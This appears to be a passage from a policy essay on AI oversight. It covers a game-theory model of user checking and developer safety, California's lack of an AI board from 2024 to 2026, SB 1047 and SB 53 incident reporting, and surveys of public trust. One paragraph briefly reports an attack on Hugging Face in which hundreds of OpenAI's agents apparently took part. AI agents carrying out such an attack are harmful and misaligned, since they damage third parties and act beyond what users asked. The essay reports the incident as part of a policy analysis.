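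*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) redefines trust as users checking on a developer less often when they deal with it repeatedly. The regulator isn't a player in this model and appears only as a penalty for unsafe systems. Several of the researchers also worked on the earlier model.

Suppose a developer earns 4 from each use of its system and can save 0.5 by being unsafe, at the risk of a penalty of 0.1. Against users who never check, it earns 3.9 by being unsafe and 3.5 by being safe, so it chooses to be unsafe. A user who checks every time will leave after one bad experience, so being unsafe earns the developer an average of only 0.39 a round over ten rounds. Careful users can therefore give a developer a reason to be safe even when the official penalty is weak.

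Some users in the model check every round until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, then check a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds, their total checking cost is less than half that of users who always check. In the simulations with the weak penalty, all developers became safe when the checking cost was low. At a checking cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and most users eventually stopped using AI.

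An oversight body could do the checking once and publish the results, so a hospital could read a report instead of hiring its own testers. That should increase safety and justified trust. A body that reassured people but published nothing could make matters worse, because users would stop checking while the penalty for developers stayed small.

Both models use assumed numbers, so neither can predict how much trust DIGIT will create. They still give good reason to base trust in a regulator on what it has done, and to keep checking it.

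### California without a board, 2024–2026

California had no dedicated AI oversight board from the September 2024 veto to the end of 2026. During that time, the public learned about the most serious incidents mainly from the companies involved. METR, a private nonprofit, also investigated the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, according to a lawyer quoted by Newsweek. Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, but the best evidence of 2026 came from outside its reporting system.

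Even without the veto, the board in the final version of SB 1047 would probably have told the public nothing about these incidents, because developers would have sent their reports to the attorney general instead. Other parts of the bill might have made more difference. The bill defined a safety incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in certain ways, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt. Developers might therefore have had to report the Hugging Face attack to the attorney general.

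The original Frontier Model Division would have published anonymized incident reports, but readers would have learned less from those than from what the companies chose to publish. A body with the power to demand logs and name the developer could have given an official judgment of whether the companies' accounts were complete. None of California's 2024 drafts provided for exactly this kind of judgment.

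The effect on trust is even harder to judge. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a 2023 survey in which 48 percent of Californians felt worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent felt optimistic or excited. In TechEquity's 2025 survey, 55 percent were more concerned than excited about AI's future and 33 percent were more excited than concerned. Opinion may have become more negative after the veto, but the two surveys asked different questions.

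Opinion was also changing nationally for reasons unrelated to a California board. In Gallup's national polls, trust in businesses' use of AI rose between 2023 and 2025, then fell in 2026, the year SB 53 took effect. Neither the veto nor SB 53 plausibly explains these national changes. New York can't serve as a comparison for these years because DIGIT is too new and New Yorkers read the same news about the break-ins.

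A fairer test could start with a poll just before January 1, 2027, when DIGIT begins receiving reports. Pollsters could ask identical questions in New York, California and a few states without a frontier AI law, then repeat them each year. They should also ask whether people have heard of the office. If hardly anyone has, an unchanged level of trust would be weak evidence of how well DIGIT works.
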